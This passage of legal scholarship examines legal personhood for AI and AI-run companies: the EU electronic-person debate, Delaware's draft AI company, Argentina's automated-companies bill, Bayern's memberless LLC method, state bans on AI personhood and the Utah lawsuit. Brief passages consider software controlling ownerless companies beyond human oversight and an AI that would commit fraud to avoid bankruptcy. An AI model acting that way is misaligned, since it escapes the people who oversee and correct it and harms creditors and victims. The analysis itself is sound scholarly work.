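The legal scholars Bartosz Brożek and Marek Jakubiec take a position between the two. They accept that a legislature could make machines legally responsible, but predict that the rules would remain "law in books" because ordinary people cannot see a machine as the author of its actions. Lenaerts and Waltermann answer that popular ideas are less fixed than this and that changes in the law can alter them. In one of their examples, the German film company Ufa cancelled its contract with the Jewish director Erik Charell in 1933 under a clause covering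 illness, death "or a similar reason". In 1936 the country's highest court accepted that being Jewish was a similar reason. The case shows how quickly judges can change their idea of a legal person, though it is weaker evidence about what the public will believe of a machine.

A parliament could validly make the delivery software a legal person with a one-sentence statute, but this could settle very little. The owner of the burnt warehouse could then sue the software, and the judge would still have to decide who should receive the claim on its behalf and whether anyone else had to pay.

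## Companies run by AI: proposed grants and a disputed existing one

A legislature that wants software to do business in its own right can make the software a legal person, or it can create a company for the software to run. The European Parliament considered the first option in 2017. A draft law in Delaware and a bill in Argentina take the second, and some American lawyers think existing company law already lets software run a company.

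### Electronic persons in Europe

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robots by 396 votes to 123. In paragraph 59, Parliament asked the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, to study six ways of dealing with damage caused by robots. The first five concerned insurance, compensation funds and a register linking robots to their funds. The sixth, in paragraph 59(f), was to create a new legal status "in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated robots would become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

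This would have been a grant to the robot itself. If a delivery robot burned down a warehouse, the robot would owe the compensation, without any need for a company. The resolution did not list what an electronic person could own, but a victim could not collect compensation from a robot that owned nothing, so the robot would have needed a fund. Parliament also accepted that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human. Since Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation, it was only asking the Commission to consider a grant.

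In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics published an open letter against the idea. They thought the Parliament had overestimated robots and had wrongly assumed that nobody could prove liability for the damage robots cause. They also objected to each legal model that the new status might follow. A robot modelled on a natural person would have human rights, such as dignity and citizenship, which would conflict with the rights of human beings. The company model would not fit because human beings represent and direct a company, and the trust model would need a human trustee.

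The human rights objection applies only if the robot gets a natural person's status, because Savigny's juristic person has property and debts but no dignity. The objection about companies resembles the non-identity problem that Alexander and colleagues raised later. It shows that an electronic person would be unlike existing companies, but legislatures can create new legal forms. The experts' point about proof probably weakened the proposal more, because the Parliament had wanted electronic persons in order to compensate victims. If courts can already find a human or a company to pay, the main reason for the grant disappears.

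The Parliament later adopted this view. In a resolution on AI liability of 20 October 2020, it observed that harm from AI systems nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them, and concluded that giving them legal personality was "not necessary". In a resolution on intellectual property the same day, it warned that personality for AI could weaken the incentives of human creators. The EU has since placed the duties on manufacturers and users. Under its revised product liability rules, which cover products sold after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and the manufacturer must pay for harm caused by defects in it.

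### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware is the legal home of more than two million companies, whose taxes and fees provide about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. In June 2026 a state committee proposed a new kind of company for AI agents to manage. The draft, Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June and has no sponsor yet. Legislators will probably not consider it until 2027.

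Chapter 81 of the draft makes the company the legal person. An artificial intelligence company, or AIC, is "an entity distinct from the AIC's member" and can sue and be sued in its own name. The AI agent manages it. If the delivery business took this form, the company would own the van and the agent would decide where it went. When the company closed, whatever remained after paying its debts would go to the member, its only owner.

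Two clauses might suggest that the agent also becomes a person. One defines "person" to include an AI agent, but only "when used with respect to the manager", so that rules about what a person knows or does can apply to software. The other binds the agent to the company's operating agreement, its internal rules, whether or not the agent has signed it. If having any duty is enough for legal personality, this duty might make the agent a legal person. But the draft gives the agent no property and gives no one a remedy against it, and the member may change the agent's "structure, abilities, and training". The agent has duties in much the same sense as delivery robots in Virginia, which are given the duties of a pedestrian.

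The draft also deals with the problem in *Quoine v B2C2*, where the court had to ask what a programmer had known. It presumes that the agent and the company know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. Like Vaihinger's useful fictions, these rules can work whether or not software has intentions. But the presumption about knowledge could be very demanding, because a company run by a model trained on much of the internet might be presumed to know every published safety warning about its van.

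The single member can be a human being or a Delaware company, partnership or trust, but not another AIC. During the trial period only organisations can apply, so an individual would have to form one first. The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care. If the AIC loses its agent, the member must run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days. The AIC must also give the name of the member's human representative to its registered agent, the local office that receives court papers.

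Under the draft, only the member may bring a lawsuit in the company's name, and the agent could at most recommend one. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write instead that the company can sue at the agent's direction. Both have a stake in the scheme, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez as Delaware's Secretary of State and John Nay as the founder of Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership developing it.

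The member must provide enough cash to make the company "adequately capitalized". Suppose the Secretary of State sets the minimum capital at $50,000 and the company has debts of $30,000. Its total assets must then exceed $80,000, including at least $50,000 in cash or short-term securities. If it had a van worth $45,000 and $40,000 in the bank, it would have enough assets but too little cash. An adequately capitalized company must also be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its line of business.

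In return, the member gets a liability shield. If the company had adequate capital when the agent acted, the member is not liable merely because the company was its instrument. The shield does not cover a member who uses the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or who knowingly or carelessly lets it do business outside its stated purpose. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the shield is the incentive to take part.

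The rules on capital may undo some of this protection. The member must add money whenever the company needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and the company's creditors can enforce that duty. If the van burned down a warehouse and the company owed $1,000,000, the company would no longer have adequate capital. Read literally, the rule would make the member pay in the whole amount, although another clause protects the member from the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The drafters presumably did not intend this, but they have not specified where the duty ends.

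The agent must document every action in a signed log. The owner must keep the trial's records, including whatever the agent receives or produces, for at least two years after the trial ends, and state officials can inspect them. These records would help a court reconstruct what happened, but no clause requires a human to read the log while the company is operating. Hoel and Aguirre's worry about reasoning records that run to millions of documents would therefore apply here too.

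Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that businesses will use autonomous agents whatever the law does, and that a separate company gives people a defined entity to sue. But people can already sue a business that uses an agent. The draft may help victims when that business is hard to find or has no money, since the AIC must be registered and hold capital. But if the business is rich and easy to find, a victim could be worse off suing a thinly funded AIC instead.

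### Approval by committee

A founder would need official approval, not just registration, to obtain an AIC. Chapter 80 of the draft confines these companies to a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which selected businesses operate under relaxed rules and official supervision. Applicants must explain what the agent will do, how this would benefit the public and what could go wrong. A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, normally has 30 days to decide. Each use needs its own application. The committee may attach conditions and, if the responsible agency agrees, exempt the applicant from particular state rules.

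An approved company could deal only with other organisations, because the draft's definition of a "counterparty" excludes individuals. Before doing business, it would have to disclose that Delaware does not endorse it and that the trial is temporary. It could not engage in banking.

An applicant who is refused cannot appeal. After approval, the Secretary of State could suspend the owner's participation immediately and order the company dissolved if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the company's conduct was illegal, outside the approved plan or "harmful to the interests of this State or its residents". The owner could appeal to the committee, which the Secretary chairs, but the draft allows no further appeal to a court. A claim under the United States Constitution might still reach a federal judge.

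Applicants must swear that they have the "technical and operational ability" to terminate the agent. This addresses a weakness of ordinary dissolution, which ends a company but may leave its software running. The owner must be able to stop the agent at the end of the trial, or sooner if officials withdraw approval. The committee must also assess the plan for ending the trial, but no clause requires anyone to test first whether the agent can be shut down.

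The sandbox would last 30 months, and each trial would have to finish within 24. A company admitted a year after the start would therefore have at most 18 months. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. Chapter 81 gives the company "perpetual duration", subject to these limits.

This procedure resembles Thomas Sutton's request for a charter more than Salomon's registration of his company. The applicant explains the public benefit, officials decide whether to approve the application, and the company must keep to its stated purpose. The legislature also reserves the power to amend or repeal the chapter, as Story suggested in his Dartmouth College opinion. On the narrow version of the concession theory, this is a straightforward grant, since the legislature would have authorised the committee to decide.

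Some chartered corporations were better protected than these companies would be. Charles II had to persuade judges before he could take away the City of London's privileges, but Delaware's Secretary of State could order a dissolution herself. Modern applicants would be better off in other ways, because the draft sets deadlines for the committee and ties the application fee to its costs, and a refused applicant could still form an ordinary company.

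Delaware officials hope discretionary approval will be temporary. Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI commission that she wanted to move the AIC out of the sandbox if the trial went well. She also said that a new kind of company would be a "huge benefit to our state's revenues"; each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax. If the legislature eventually opened the form to anyone who met set conditions, the change would repeat the nineteenth-century move from charters to general incorporation.

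### Argentina's automated companies

The Argentine government proposed to allow AI-run companies without a trial period. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to replace the companies law of 1972. Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a law firm's summary, describes companies that could operate through AI agents without employees, provided that they put "Automated" in their names. Public registries could not restrict what the law allowed or add conditions to it. AI-run companies could therefore form by general incorporation, without a committee judging the merits of each one.

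It would also change Argentine law considerably. According to El Cronista, existing law does not provide for a company without persons, and those persons must be either human beings or legal persons represented by human beings.

The government's phrase "non-human companies" covers two forms that had different rules in the original bill. An automated company does business through algorithms or AI. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that the original text let AI take administrative decisions without specifying a responsible human. A decentralised autonomous company follows rules written into a program and keeps its records on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. The original bill required this form to have human administrators and a promoter who signed the founding document.

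The promoter has unlimited liability, but only for obligations that arise while the company is being formed, and registration releases him from them. If the company's van burned down a warehouse three years after registration, the victim could recover only from the company's assets, or from an administrator who had broken the law or abused his powers.

In both forms, the company is the legal person. Stanciuc writes that AI agents could "own and operate" a company with no shareholders, but no published account of the bill mentions a clause letting an agent own anything. The decentralised company would dissolve if its main program could never run again, but the program would not own the company's property.

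The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected to removing a clearly accountable human from a company's decisions. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari pointed out that the company burned the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Milei replied on 18 June in Oficina del Presidente Javier Milei's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), arguing that legal personality gives an organisation a net worth that people can claim against. He added that the case for making AI-run firms legal persons is stronger if they are riskier than other firms.

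This argument works only if the company has enough money to compensate victims. Delaware's draft would require a minimum level of capital, whereas Milei's reply does not mention one. Even then, a victim gains from the company's separate net worth only if there is no richer person to sue. Without an AI-run company, the business that used the AI would often be liable itself.

Milei also found a tension in Harari's argument. Harari had said that an AI may behave recklessly because it cannot go to prison, but also that it would do everything it could to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death for it. Milei concluded that AI-run firms would probably be more cautious than those run by humans. But an AI that would do anything to avoid bankruptcy might also commit fraud.

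Milei's answer about the Dutch East India Company is better. The company could fight wars and make treaties because the Dutch state had given it those powers, and a legislature can withhold them from an AI-run company. This argument uses the concession theory, since it relies on the grantor's power to decide what a company may do. Milei adds that the law could dissolve an AI-run company or seize its assets.

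Milei's reply mostly discusses personality for "an AI company", but one passage refers to "legal personality for AI", which would be a different grant. Some of his critics have also confused the two. Stanciuc reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, objected that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. This is an objection to electronic persons, whereas the Argentine bill would allow a company to own an agent that has no more standing than a laptop.

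### The Argentine government's retreat

Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister behind the bill, defended it in a Senate committee on 24 June. He said he saw no reason to think that non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The debate then stalled, but the committee resumed it in August despite criticism of the minister's proposals (Ybarra, 2026, *El oficialismo saca del congelador el proyecto de ley de sociedades*).

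On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person. She told the committee that this would ensure that someone could be held responsible if one of these companies caused a disaster. iProfesional described the change as the end of companies without human participation.

The announcement left some doubt about whether a human being must supervise the company. Bullrich promised "physical, human" control, but she also said the company's administrators should include at least one legal person competent to supervise automated systems. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) likewise reports that the responsible person could be a human being or a legal person. If one automated company could supervise another, the chain of responsibility might never reach a human being. The final text could prevent this by keeping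 the existing requirement that human beings represent legal persons.

Other Argentine politicians also had objections. *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, a separate bill in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, combines automated companies with rules on human responsibility. In *Resolución Nº 14*, the provincial senate of Corrientes asked its representatives in Buenos Aires to protect the province's powers when they considered the government's bill. Politicians who agree that companies need a grant from the state can still disagree about which part of the state should control it.

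In late August the government was still negotiating changes to the bill to win votes (Beraza, 2026, *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*). The full Senate was not going to vote before the second week of September. No vote appears to have been reported since, so the bill was probably still pending in early December 2026.

### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that software can already control an American company that has no human owner. His method uses the limited liability company, or LLC. An LLC's owners, called members, can write most of its rules themselves in an operating agreement. Bayern's steps are:

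1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement for the company.
3. The agreement provides that the company will act as the software decides.
4. The founder withdraws, and the company has no members.

If this works, the delivery company is still the legal person and still owns the van. But the software now controls everything the company owns, and no member can overrule or replace it. Bayern thinks this gives software many of the practical benefits of personality without new legislation.

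The main obstacle is a rule in a 2006 uniform act, on which several states have based their statutes, that dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days with no members. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule. The act lists the rules that an agreement may not change, and the list includes a court's power to dissolve the company but not the 90-day rule. He suggests that if a court rejected this argument, the founder could set up two companies, make each the only member of the other, and withdraw from both.

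The lawyer Matthew Scherer disagreed in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He thought that Bayern had misread the statutes, which assume that companies have members, and that courts would be unlikely to find a permission that legislators had never meant to give. The uniform act supports him by defining an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, or of a sole member, so it is unclear whose agreement it is once the last member has left. The 90 days also look more like time to find a new member than a rule that founders can remove.

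Scherer therefore probably has the better argument about a company with no members. His argument is weaker against two companies that own each other, because each has a member. A judge might still treat the arrangement as a sham. Corporate law stops a subsidiary from voting the shares it holds in its parent, since managers could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves in office. But LLC statutes give founders more freedom, and no court appears to have ruled on Bayern's method.

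Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, thought Bayern was right and found the result alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that algorithms could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries. He expected such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller to punish helps most. A company would also give the algorithm an identity, letting it trade and accumulate wealth without revealing that no human was in charge.

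LoPucki doubted that governments could stop this. Companies can move easily from one legal system to another, and states that earn fees from them compete to offer attractive rules. Governments also often do not know who controls the companies they register. In March 2025 the US Treasury made it harder to find out by exempting American companies from a new duty to report their owners. A founder needs only one state that allows the arrangement, so Scherer's reading would have to prevail almost everywhere to remove LoPucki's worry. Other states would then let the company make contracts within their borders unless they had clearly refused, under the presumption in *Bank of Augusta v. Earle*.

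Delaware's draft would block both of Bayern's methods for AICs. An AIC without a member would have to dissolve, and its operating agreement could not change this. Two AICs could not own each other, because one could not be a member of another. But the draft would not change the law on ordinary LLCs. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez recall that Nay argued in 2023 that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. If that is correct, a founder whom the committee turned down could try to set up such a company as an ordinary LLC.

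### Whether an unintended grant counts

If Bayern is right, some legislatures have authorised ownerless companies controlled by software without considering the idea. They were trying to let small businesses arrange their own affairs. It seems strange to call the result an act of legislative will.

Salomon's case suggests that such a grant would still be valid, because the House of Lords upheld a company of a kind that Parliament had probably not foreseen. Anyone who defends the concession theory by calling a companies statute a standing offer must accept such results, since an offer open to anyone who meets its terms also covers cases that the legislators did not consider.

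Bayern and Scherer disagree about what the statute's grant of legal personality covers. Bayern relies on the statute's wording, while Scherer also considers its assumptions and purpose. Neither argument requires that software could have a company without a statute, so both are compatible with the concession theory. Under Bayern's method, the company becomes a legal person through registration and the AI remains its decision-maker, so the method is not an example of an AI becoming a person without a grant.

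The method does make it harder to say that the future of AI in company law is purely a matter of legislative will. An ownerless company that satisfies the statute has legislative approval only in the sense that the legislature enacted the statute, because legislators have not actually made a decision about AI. In practice, a founder and a lawyer would have made that decision, and it would stand until the legislature changed the law.

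Savigny's idea of tacit consent does not remove this difficulty, because it requires the state to know what it is tolerating. Delaware's Secretary of State evidently knows about the argument, since she co-wrote an article that repeats Nay's version of it. But she is not the legislature, and the state is not publicly known to have dealt with any ownerless company run by AI. If the legislature learned of one and let the state keep collecting its annual tax, that would come much closer to tacit consent.

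A legislature that objected could amend its LLC statute to dissolve any company without a human in its chain of ownership. The delivery company would then have to sell the van and pay its creditors, and the statute would need to specify who received any money left over. The software would have no claim to that money because it had never owned the van.

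## Laws refusing AI personhood, and the power of courts to recognise it

Delaware and Argentina are considering letting software run companies, but four other American states have passed laws against treating software itself as a person. Idaho's came first, in 2022. Tammy Nichols, then a member of the state's House of Representatives, warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels with robot staff, as Liebman (2026) recounts in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, a critical study of such laws. The Idaho Legislature passed *House Bill 720* (2022), which provides that environmental elements, AI, non-human animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood".

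Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023) reproduces a second sentence, which preserves the status of any corporation or other legal entity that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022. Read strictly, this sentence would not protect a company formed in August 2022. But such a company probably needs no protection, because the list of excluded things does not include companies, unless a company counts as an inanimate object.

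North Dakota's legislators considered a much broader ban in 2023. According to Liebman, the original bill denied personhood, and "any right personhood entails", to corporations and governmental entities as well as to AI. Taken literally, it would have stopped the state from owning property such as roads. The legislature replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's code. Liebman therefore does not count North Dakota among the states with a ban. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four such states, probably including North Dakota.

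Utah's statute, in force since 1 May 2024, expressly binds the courts, the Legislature, local councils, and any other state or local body that can decide disputes or make rules. Its list of things excluded from personhood starts with AI and also includes land, weather, plants and astronomical objects.

Tennessee has passed a similar law, which excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the Tennessee Code. Accounts from mid-2026 differ on whether the bill passed, but the legislation tracker FastDemocracy records that it became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April 2026, after votes of 93 to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate. The law firm Orrick lists it under 23 April, which may be the day the governor signed it.

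A definition like Tennessee's is narrower than Utah's ban. If a Tennessee statute lets "any person" apply for a licence, software cannot apply. But the definition applies only to the state's statutes, and does not expressly stop a judge from treating software as a person under the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case.

### Two verbs in Utah's ban

In Utah, a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" anything on the list. Granting personhood presupposes that the thing lacks it, while recognizing personhood, in the strict sense, presupposes that the thing already has it.

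Under the concession theory, Utah's ban on granting AI personhood should be enough, because software without a grant has no personhood for a court to recognise. The drafters may have banned recognition as well to stop a judge from claiming only to have found a status that already existed. Idaho's law doesn't mention recognition, so a lawyer there could try that argument, though a judge would probably decide that the legislature had meant to exclude it. Under the real-entity theory, the ban on recognition is more troubling than the ban on granting. If an AI could be a person before the law dealt with it, Utah would be ordering its officials to ignore a fact.

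The ban on recognising AI personhood also has a use that concession theorists can accept. Suppose a foreign parliament makes the delivery software a legal person, and the software sues a bakery in Salt Lake City over an unpaid bill. A Utah judge who heard the case would be giving effect to the foreign parliament's grant of personhood rather than making a new one, and the ban would forbid that too.

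Utah defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual, or those of "a person other than an individual". The ban therefore covers a company's status as well as a human being's. It is less clear whether the ban covers a single right. If a later statute let software hold a fund to pay for accidents, a judge who thought that holding any right makes something a person would see a conflict with the ban, but a judge who shared Kurki's view that a person holds a large bundle of rights and duties might not.

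### Declaring that AI is not sentient

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient" as well as denying them legal personhood. It would also bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as a company's director or manager, so unlike the four enacted laws it would directly restrict AI-run companies. The bill lapses at the end of December 2026 unless the legislature passes it first. A Missouri bill of 2025, called the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, combined a similar declaration with rules making humans and companies liable for harm, but it did not pass that year.

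The concession theory does not need such a declaration, because sentience is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personality. Companies are legal persons though they feel nothing, and the ability to suffer has not made elephants legal persons in any American state. A legislature can decide who may own property, but a statute cannot change whether software can feel. If researchers later found that some AI system could suffer, the declaration would be false, but the refusal of personhood would be as valid as before.

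Tennessee's legislators seem to have accepted this view, or at least to have preferred a shorter bill. Their bill originally also defined "life" and "natural person". LegiList's *SB 837* shows that a Senate amendment of 6 April 2026 removed both definitions and kept only the exclusion of machines from "person".

### Arguments for and against the laws

Supporters of Idaho's law defended it mainly on the grounds of property rights. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a campaign group, described the right to own and control animals, natural resources and technology as among the most fundamental, and thought the law would protect that right. The concern makes sense for anyone who has paid for software and expects to be able to replace it. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reports that in Utah, Representative Norm Thurston argued that giving such things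 a person's rights would create "a whole morass of problems", and that personhood was the wrong tool for whatever its advocates wanted to achieve. Some of those advocates wanted to get more water to the shrinking Great Salt Lake.

The sponsors of Tennessee's law pointed to robots appointed as chief executives, chatbots that people had tried to run for office in Wyoming and abroad, and deaths linked to AI companions, according to the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). The law helps most with elections, because an official can cite it when refusing a chatbot's nomination papers. It helps less with the other two problems, since directors may still follow an AI's advice on every decision, and a family suing over a chatbot would have sued its maker even without the law.

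A better argument for the laws is that a judge who declared the delivery software a person in a single lawsuit could not also set its minimum capital, make its owner buy insurance or create a public register. Without these safeguards, the owner of a burnt warehouse could be left £900,000 short. A legislature can provide all of them in one statute, and it may reasonably want to stop judges from granting personhood before it has done so.

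The AI Frontiers essay treats the bans as premature, since they take an option away from judges before anyone knows what later systems will be like. A legislature can repeal a ban at any time, as defenders can point out, but repeal takes debating time and a majority in both chambers, and any system the ban wrongly excluded would have no vote to help bring it about. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how likely AIs are to have interests that matter, and on whether judges would notice those interests sooner than legislators would.

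Liebman also argues that the sponsors used dubious stories to create a moral panic, and that the laws conflict with both leading theories of personhood, Kurki's and the older view that having any right or duty is enough to be a legal person. Neither theory limits personhood to human beings, but Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's law, said that the law identifies personhood "as a human being, and that's it".

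Companies are a counterexample to Brooks's description, but the statute itself is easier to defend. Both the fiction and concession theories allow the law to give personality to almost anything or withhold it, so a list of exclusions contradicts neither. Liebman also cites Linda Halsey, who argued in 2024 that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the personhood of corporations that operate through AI. But an AI-run company is a person because it is a company, and Idaho's law does not change that status.

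### The suit against Utah's law

The Nonhuman Rights Project, the group behind the New York chimpanzee cases, sued Utah on 29 January 2025. Brooks had cited the group's attempt to free Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, as a reason for his bill. In *Complaint for Declaratory Relief*, the group's lawyers, Ban and Davis, ask the court to declare that the whole law violates the state constitution. The group's concern is animals, but if it won, the ruling would also void the ban on AI personhood.

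Ban and Davis argue that common-law courts can create legal persons and have done so for centuries. In 1902, for example, the US Supreme Court wrote that a ship "acquires a personality of her own" at her launch and becomes liable for her obligations. When Utah adopted the common law in 1898, they say, its judges received the power to create new persons. They conclude that a legislature that dictates the outcome of every future personhood case is doing the judges' work, which the constitution's separation of powers forbids.

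They also argue that one legislature cannot bind the next. The ban applies to "the Legislature" with no time limit, so on their reading it permanently rules out personhood. They rely on a clause in the Utah constitution against any law "granting irrevocably any franchise, privilege or immunity". Utah also lets people leave money in trust for a cat or dog. The lawyers argue that this makes the animal a legal person with one right, which they say the ban has destroyed without replacing it.

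In *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof*, the state's lawyers, Wolf and Barlow, answer that a later legislature can amend or repeal this law like any other. On judges' power, they cite a 2019 decision in which Utah's Supreme Court accepted that the legislature may override common-law rulings. They add that the group has suffered no injury of its own and that someone with an actual pet trust would be a better plaintiff. They also argue that animal personhood is a political question, since courts have no standards for deciding whether dolphins deserve more rights than dogs, or what rights, if any, ants should have.

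In reply, Ban and Davis accept in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum Opposing Motion Authorized by Rule 12(b)* that the legislature may reverse particular common-law rulings, but deny that it may remove the courts' power over a whole subject in advance. They cite a 2021 case in which Utah's Supreme Court held that trial judges could use their common-law authority to decide petitions for a change of legal sex. They also insist that they are asking only for the possibility of animal personhood to be left open, not for anyone to make an animal a person.

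The state has the stronger argument about future legislatures, because the constitutional clause prohibits irrevocable grants and a refusal is not a grant. If legal personality counts as a franchise or privilege, the clause would matter more to an AI that had received it, because Utah could not make the grant irrevocable. The ban on the Legislature has little practical force anyway, since a majority large enough to make software a person could repeal the ban in the same bill.

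The argument about judges' powers is harder to settle. Legislatures have often abolished common-law claims in advance, such as lawsuits over broken engagements, and few people think this usurped the courts. Utah's law goes further because it covers every right a judge might ever give to anything on a long list. But the plaintiffs could not cite a Utah ruling that had made any of those things a person, so apart from the pet trusts it is hard to identify a remedy anyone has lost. Even the pet trusts may be safe, because pet-trust statutes usually let a human enforce the trust for the animal.

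The state's motion slightly undermines its own case where Wolf and Barlow describe personhood as a status for humans and for entities recognised "by both the legislature and common law". Read literally, that would mean a new kind of company needs recognition from judges as well as legislators. They presumably meant that recognition by either is enough, but then the common law can add persons until a statute stops it, which is most of what their opponents claim about the common law's history.

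According to Davis (2025), in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, the state made its motion on 21 March 2025 and the Nonhuman Rights Project replied on 4 April. In its year-end message to supporters, *The future of justice is not just for humans* (2025), the group lists the suit among its achievements and mentions no ruling.

### Persons that courts accepted

The historical claim in the Utah suit also tests the narrow version of the concession theory, under which only the legislature, or someone it authorises, can create an artificial person. If judges have accepted persons that no legislature created, the narrow version is wrong about the past.

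The Hindu idol is the hardest case for the view that legal personality must come from a statute or charter. In *Mullick v Mullick* (1925), members of a Calcutta family disagreed over whether one of them could take the family's idol to his own house during his turn to conduct its worship. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for British India, described the idol as a "juristic entity" that could sue and be sued. It relied on long-established authority, which rested on Hindu religious custom and the courts' acceptance of that custom, and did not look for a statute or charter that had made the idol a person. It then sent the case back so that somebody with no stake in the dispute could represent the idol.

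An English court went further in *Bumper Development v Commissioner of Police* (1991). A labourer in Tamil Nadu had dug up a bronze figure of the god Siva near a ruined temple, and a Canadian company later bought it in London. The police seized it while the British Museum was restoring it. The temple itself was one of the claimants, acting through a representative. The Court of Appeal acknowledged that English law confined legal personality to corporations and similar bodies, and that the temple was on one view "little more than a pile of stones". But it let the temple sue because the temple was a legal person under the law of Tamil Nadu and accepting it would not offend English public policy.

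The English judges accepted the temple as a person although no English statute had made it one, which seems to count against narrow concession. But they treated the temple much as Taney had treated the Georgia bank, as something that another legal system had made and that their own could accept out of courtesy. They did not claim to have created a person. The case shows that a court can recognise, in the strict sense, a person made elsewhere. It leaves open how the temple became a person in India, and the same question arises for the idol.

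In *Taff Vale Railway v Amalgamated Society of Railway Servants* (1901), a railway company sued a trade union in the union's name over a strike in South Wales. The union was not a corporation, and the Trade Union Act 1871 had barred unions from registering as companies. The House of Lords still allowed the suit, and the union paid £23,000 in damages. The judges reasoned that Parliament had let registered unions hold property and act through agents, and could not have meant to let them do harm without being liable for it. The case is a weaker counterexample to concession theory than writers sometimes suggest, because the judges relied on a statute, even though Parliament had avoided making unions into companies. In 1906 Parliament protected union funds from most such claims.

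American courts have also recognised companies before they legally existed. Under the doctrine of the de facto corporation, a business counts as a corporation if a statute allowed people to form one, the founders tried in good faith to comply, and they acted as a corporation. In *Cantor v Sunshine Greenery* (1979), a New Jersey company signed a lease two days before the state filed its certificate of incorporation. The landlord wanted the man who had signed for the company to pay personally, but the court held that the company was already a de facto corporation and could be the tenant.

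This doctrine also depends on a statute, since it applies only where the founders could have formed a proper corporation under one. Traditionally, it also prevented private parties such as the landlord from challenging the business's existence, but the state could still bring proceedings to do so. That exception fits the concession theory well, because the state is the party that grants corporate status.

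The High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand acted with less support when it declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons on 20 March 2017. It reasoned partly from the idol cases and appointed three officials to act for the rivers. Ten days later it extended the status to glaciers, lakes, forests and the air. The state government appealed, asking, among other things, who would have to pay if a river flooded and drowned people, and how one state's officials could act for a river that flows through several. In July 2017 the Supreme Court of India suspended the ruling on the two rivers without deciding whether it was right.

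### Narrow and broad concession

A defender of the narrow version could argue that a legislature indirectly authorised each of these persons. British rulers had told their Indian courts since the 1770s to apply Hindu law to Hindus in religious matters, so perhaps they had authorised whatever persons Hindu law contained. Utah's legislature adopted the common law, so perhaps it authorised the persons that judges would add. But if a general instruction to decide cases by certain rules is enough, practically every court has authority to create persons, and the narrow version becomes the broad one, on which any organ of the state can grant legal personality.

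The broad version fits all these cases, but it may fit any case. Whenever a judge accepts an idol, a union or a river as a party, a concession theorist can call the acceptance a grant. The theorist could say the same if a judge accepted the delivery software on the ground that it had been a person all along. If no judgment could contradict the theory, it seems to be only the tautology that the law recognises whatever it recognises.

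The best reply is to specify who has the power to grant personality. Every legal system has rules about which bodies can decide questions of status and whose decision prevails when they disagree. An official act grants personality only if those rules give the official that power, so the theory excludes many purported grants. A mayor, for example, could not make the delivery software a person by issuing it a certificate. A High Court can make a river a person, but a higher court can suspend that grant, and a legislature can usually override both courts.

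It also contradicts Gierke. On this account nothing becomes an artificial person simply because of its nature, and a competent body that ends the status is changing the law, whereas for Gierke it might be denying a fact. The New York case of *Byrn* (1972) illustrates the difference. Robert Byrn, a law professor acting as guardian for foetuses, challenged the state's liberal abortion law, arguing that a foetus is a living human being and so a person. The state's highest court did not dispute the biology. It held that attaching legal personality is a policy decision and, in a passage that Liebman quotes, "not a question of biological or 'natural' correspondence". The court added that the decision belongs to the legislature "in most instances", subject to the constitution. Because "in most instances" leaves judges some role, *Byrn* supports the broad version better than the narrow one.

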